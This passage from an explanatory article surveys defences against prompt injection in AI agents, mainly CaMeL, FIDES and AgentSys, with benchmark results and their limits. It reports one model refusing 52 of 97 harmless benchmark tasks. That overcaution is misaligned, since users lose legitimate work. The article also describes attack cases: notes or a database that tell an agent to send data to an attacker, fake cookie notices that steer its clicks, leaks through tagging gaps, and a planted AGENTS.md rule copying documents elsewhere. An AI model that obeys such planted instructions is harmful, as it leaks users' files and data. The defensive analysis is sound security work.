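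Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake could let untrusted text reach the privileged model. It also fails if the user pastes hostile text into the request.

### The plan as a program

CaMeL keeps the two models but has the privileged model write the whole plan as a program before anything reads the notes. The program uses a restricted form of Python, a common programming language. For the request about Bob, it might look like this:

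```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting with Bob")
name     = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes, format=Email)
document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, also ordinary software, runs the program line by line. The hostile instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which can only return a value. The program fetches one file and sends one email, and no model changes the program after reading the notes. The attacker therefore can't get the agent to send all the user's files.

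The attacker could still get one file by falsifying both the document's name and the address. CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", deals with this by attaching tags called capabilities to every value. These record where the value came from and who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). The address came from the notes, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted, even though it looks like any other address.

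Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the call and the tags, then allows or denies the call. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a policy that allows an email to be sent without asking the user only if the user already trusts the recipient. If the address is unknown, the system can ask the user. Another policy might refuse to send a private document to anyone who isn't allowed to read it. That would help if the attacker left Bob's address alone but changed the document's name to that of a salary list.

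The policy can't verify that an address is Bob's. If the user has never written to Bob, his real address triggers the same question as the stranger's, and the user has to know which one is Bob's. An attacker could make that harder by choosing an address that looks like Bob's. Still, the question comes at the right moment and concerns one specific address.

Someone also has to write these policies and keep them up to date. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this burden and the risk that users will tire of approval requests. They also write that CaMeL doesn't fully solve prompt injection. Willison still considers it the first credible defence that doesn't just add more AI.

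### What the guarantee covers

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, define CaMeL's guarantee precisely. In simplified form, it concerns two steps:

plan = P(u, e)

actions = plan(d)

P is the privileged model, u is the user's request, and e is other information the harness trusts, such as tool descriptions. d is everything the tools return while the plan runs. Because P makes the plan without seeing d, hostile text in the notes can't add a tool call. This property is called control-flow integrity, a term from conventional computer security. If the harness also enforces a policy on every tool call, hostile text can't cause anything the policy forbids.

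Untrusted data can still affect the agent's actions, by supplying a false address or by determining which branch of the program runs. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call the second "branch steering". They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Plans for these agents often include a step for closing a cookie notice. The researchers put a fake notice inside an advertisement, and when the agent clicked it, the attacker's website opened. It is hard to write a policy for such an agent because a click has no fixed meaning, whereas software can check an email's recipient.

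The guarantee also assumes that u and e are clean. A poisoned tool description, like those in the ECLIPSE attacks, would go straight to the privileged model. The guarantee further assumes that the interpreter tracks every value correctly, but Garby, Gordon and Sands found in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) that it does not.

One gap arises when a program changes a variable only under some condition. Suppose a program sets a variable called "rich" to true, then changes it to false if a customer's secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change and, with a suitable arrangement of conditions, CaMeL leaves "rich" tagged as public, although its value reveals something about the balance. A later line can then send an email that depends on "rich". An outsider can't write the program, so exploiting this would presumably require a plan that already contained this pattern.

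The other gap comes from a loop outside the interpreter that reruns failed attempts. Each attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret through whether a policy blocked it. One fact is seldom serious, but 20 would be enough to work out a whole-dollar balance below about a million. Peters-Gill and colleagues' version doesn't retry failed programs, so it avoids this leak but inherits the gap in tracking.

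Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL has no mathematical proof that its tracking is sound, and that its designers call work on such a proof a "crucial direction". They built an alternative with a computer-checked proof of its central theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that changing the untrusted inputs can't change the distribution of outcomes an observer sees, except by affecting whether the program finishes. Programmers can relax this guarantee only through an explicit instruction that a reviewer can find. An agent built this way resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks in a banking test. Those two may have succeeded because the policy didn't forbid them, which is possible even when software is proven to enforce its policy.

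### Designs that let the agent read more

CaMeL's privileged model commits to a plan without seeing any results. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that instead plans one step at a time. Its planner can read trusted results directly, while the harness hides untrusted ones behind variable names.

Each piece of data carries two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, x and y, the result is untrusted if either was, and only people allowed to read both may read it:

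readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Alice and Bob may read the meeting notes but only Bob may read the document, an email based on both can go only to Bob. Costa and colleagues' main policy allows an action with consequences only if nothing untrusted influenced it. They also describe a finer version for messages, which requires only the recipient to come from trusted data. Under that version, FIDES would refuse to send anything to an address taken from the notes.

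If the plan depends on something in untrusted text, the planner can send a question to a quarantined model and restrict the form of the answer. For example, the question might be whether the notes contain a request from Bob, with yes and no as the only allowed answers. An attacker can still falsify the answer, but can't use a yes or no to pass an instruction to the planner.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) includes these ideas among six patterns for building agents. In all six, untrusted input must not be able to trigger actions with harmful consequences once the agent has read it.

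| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything | Change what a call contains, such as an email's text |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a limited answer | Get its own document misjudged |
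| Dual model | A privileged model plans and a quarantined model reads | Falsify an extracted value |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Falsify a value, unless a policy blocks the call |
| Context minimisation | The harness removes the user's text before the model writes its answer | Influence the action chosen before the removal |

The researchers doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. They recommend building narrower agents that can't attempt arbitrary tasks. Of their ten case studies, the software engineering one is closest to Claude Code and Codex, and the dual model is the only pattern they match to it.

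*AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentSys, a system that gives up the guarantee in order to keep more flexibility. Before each tool call, the main agent declares which fields it needs, such as a document's name and an address. A temporary worker agent reads the raw result and returns only those fields, and the harness then discards the rest. If a worker tries to take an action with side effects, another model checks whether the action fits the user's request.

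The main agent reads text fields, which can still contain an instruction, and the checking model examines only the workers' actions, not the main agent's. So in the example with Bob, the main agent would apparently send the document to the stranger's address without any check.

### How the designs score on AgentDojo

Most of these systems have results on AgentDojo, the benchmark on which adaptive attacks beat MetaSecAlign. It contains 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a bank, the chat service Slack and a travel agency. The version used for most published results also has 629 security cases, each combining one of these tasks with an attacker's goal. The hostile instruction arrives in something a tool returns, such as an email or a web page.

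Debenedetti and colleagues write that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. When two other groups ran CaMeL on the benchmark, no attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed only about 30% of the ordinary tasks. The table's last two columns give the share of tasks solved without an attack.

| System | Model | Successful attacks | Solved without defence | Solved with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, tested by Wen and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 63.5% | 30.0% |
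| AgentSys | GPT-4o-mini | 0.8% | 63.5% | 64.4% |
| FIDES | GPT-4o | 0% | 84% | 50% |

The other run of CaMeL appears in *SecureClaw* (2026), a paper on a competing system. CaMeL solved 29 of the 97 tasks and SecureClaw solved 59, although SecureClaw did not stop every attack. The groups behind both runs had their own systems to promote and had to adapt CaMeL's code to their tests. GPT-4o-mini is also a small, old model, and CaMeL needs a model that can write a correct program without seeing the data. The 30% figure therefore probably understates how many tasks CaMeL would solve with a current model.

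The figures for FIDES are averages over the four settings. Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES solved 8 percentage points more tasks than a simple planner bound by the same policies, but it solved about 34 points fewer than an unprotected agent. The test also favoured FIDES because the researchers labelled a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels relied on advance knowledge of where attacks would come from. A real developer would have to guess or label far more data as untrusted, which would block more tasks.

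AgentSys looks best in the table because it solved as many tasks as the unprotected agent. Much of its protection came from isolating raw results. Attacks succeeded only 2.2% of the time even with the checking model and the cleaning of suspicious text both removed, compared with 30.7% without any defence. Wen and colleagues report that AgentSys also held up against adaptive attackers.

Garby and colleagues found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it solved. Two other groups, Peters-Gill and colleagues and Foerster and colleagues, tested CaMeL without any policies, so their results show how well it protects the plan but not how it would perform with the checks that stop a falsified address.

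AgentDojo may also have become too easy to be a good test of defences. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL. They warn that this doesn't show general robustness, since stronger attacks have succeeded against every frontier model in a large public competition. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark's simulated settings with attacks. The main reason to prefer CaMeL over a well-trained model is therefore the argument from its design, which also holds for attacks nobody has tried yet.

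### Why several secure agents can be insecure together

CaMeL's argument applies only to a single agent, but many products use one agent to coordinate others. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL and running GPT-5.2. A coordinator took the user's request, one helper read a database, and another sent messages. The user asked the system to send a summary of all job applicants to Julie on Slack. The database contained a hostile instruction to send the data to an outside email address as well.

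The coordinator and the database agent followed their plans exactly. The coordinator then put the summary, which still contained the hostile instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the coordinator as its user, so its privileged model read the whole request as trusted and wrote a plan that sent the summary to Julie and to the attacker.

The researchers call this boundary laundering. They prove that any system of two or more such agents loses the guarantee if even one tool returns untrusted data and the agents can use a tool's result in a request to another agent. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives each request two channels, one for the instruction and one for values that came from tools. The receiving agent's privileged model reads the instruction but sees only the names of the values. The interpreter refuses to run a call that mixes the two channels.

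To test it, they divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and used a larger set of 949 attacks for each model:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every attack that got past CaMeL in the individual agents was boundary laundering. The proof applies to agents arranged in a tree, where each one takes requests from a single parent, so it doesn't cover agents that exchange messages as equals in a group chat, as the OpenClaw agents did in the AgentWorm trials.

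### A planted file counts as trusted

CaMeL protects the plan from data that tools return, but a harness loads an instruction file before any tool runs. Suppose the user in the example has a planted AGENTS.md with a rule to copy every outgoing document to an "archive" address. If the harness passes that file to the privileged model as part of e, the model will probably include a second email in the plan. The interpreter then runs the plan as written, so control-flow integrity holds even though the attacker helped to write the plan.

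A policy that lets the agent send documents only to people in the user's contacts would still stop the copy to the archive address. A policy that only rejects addresses from untrusted data would allow it, because this address came from a file the harness trusts.

FIDES has the same limit. Costa and colleagues assume that the agent's configuration, its system messages and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, and an instruction file would normally belong with these. AgentDojo's scores don't measure this problem, because its attacks arrive only in tool results.

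A harness could treat AGENTS.md as untrusted until somebody approves it, but this again raises the question of how to establish a control file's provenance. Before approval, the privileged model couldn't read the file, so the agent would have to work without the project's instructions.

CaMeL would make it harder to plant such a file through a document. In Zenity's attack on OpenClaw, the agent added a chat channel while processing a document. A plan to summarise a document has no line that changes the agent's settings, so the document's text could at most have spoiled the summary. But CaMeL would not have kept the malicious file out of the Downloads folder or stopped NVIDIA's software package from writing one, because both files could be created without the agent's plan.

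The harness also has to keep CaMeL's tags on anything the agent saves to memory, much as Zha and Wang's defence labels files. If it gives the privileged model an untagged note in a later session, any attacker's text in it reaches the planner. Peters-Gill and colleagues give a similar warning about conversation history carried into a later request.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

An agent can't plan some tasks without reading the data. To complete a user's to-do list, for example, it must first read the list. Going by Costa and colleagues' percentages, about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks are of this kind, most in the banking and Slack settings. Many of the banking tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions, and FIDES blocked these, as it was designed to. The harness has no way to distinguish instructions the user wrote in the file from instructions an attacker wrote.

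In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, most of the ordinary tasks that failed under CaMeL did so because the model had committed to a plan too early. An unprotected agent that finds something unexpected can call another tool, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already includes that possibility.

Foerster and colleagues respond by having the privileged model plan for many possibilities. Their plans for computer use averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. Agents using this method kept up to 57% of the performance of unprotected frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. The planner can't see the screen, but the method works because routine obstacles, such as cookie notices and failed clicks, are predictable even when the details of the screen are not.

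Better models reduce the loss in task success further. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average and by less than one point for those two. With OpenAI's o1 model, which reasons at length before answering, FIDES solved 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. If this trend continues, the loss may become acceptable for office work with predictable steps, such as sending Bob his document.

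Coding agents are a harder case because even a perfect planner, asked to make failing tests pass, can't know which files to change before it has read the errors. Foerster and colleagues accept that separating the two models has a fundamental limit when the untrusted data specifies which actions the task needs. FIDES can let the planner choose from a short list, which works for deciding whether to schedule a meeting. It doesn't help if one of the options is to follow the setup steps in a README, because the README's author then decides what happens.

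Shell commands weaken the guarantee even when the plan is fixed. A plan might have the quarantined model write a bug fix, then save it in the project and run the tests. An attacker who influences the quarantined model can put harmful code into the fix, and running the tests will execute that code without changing the plan. A policy could forbid running code that untrusted text has influenced, but much of a programmer's work involves running such code.
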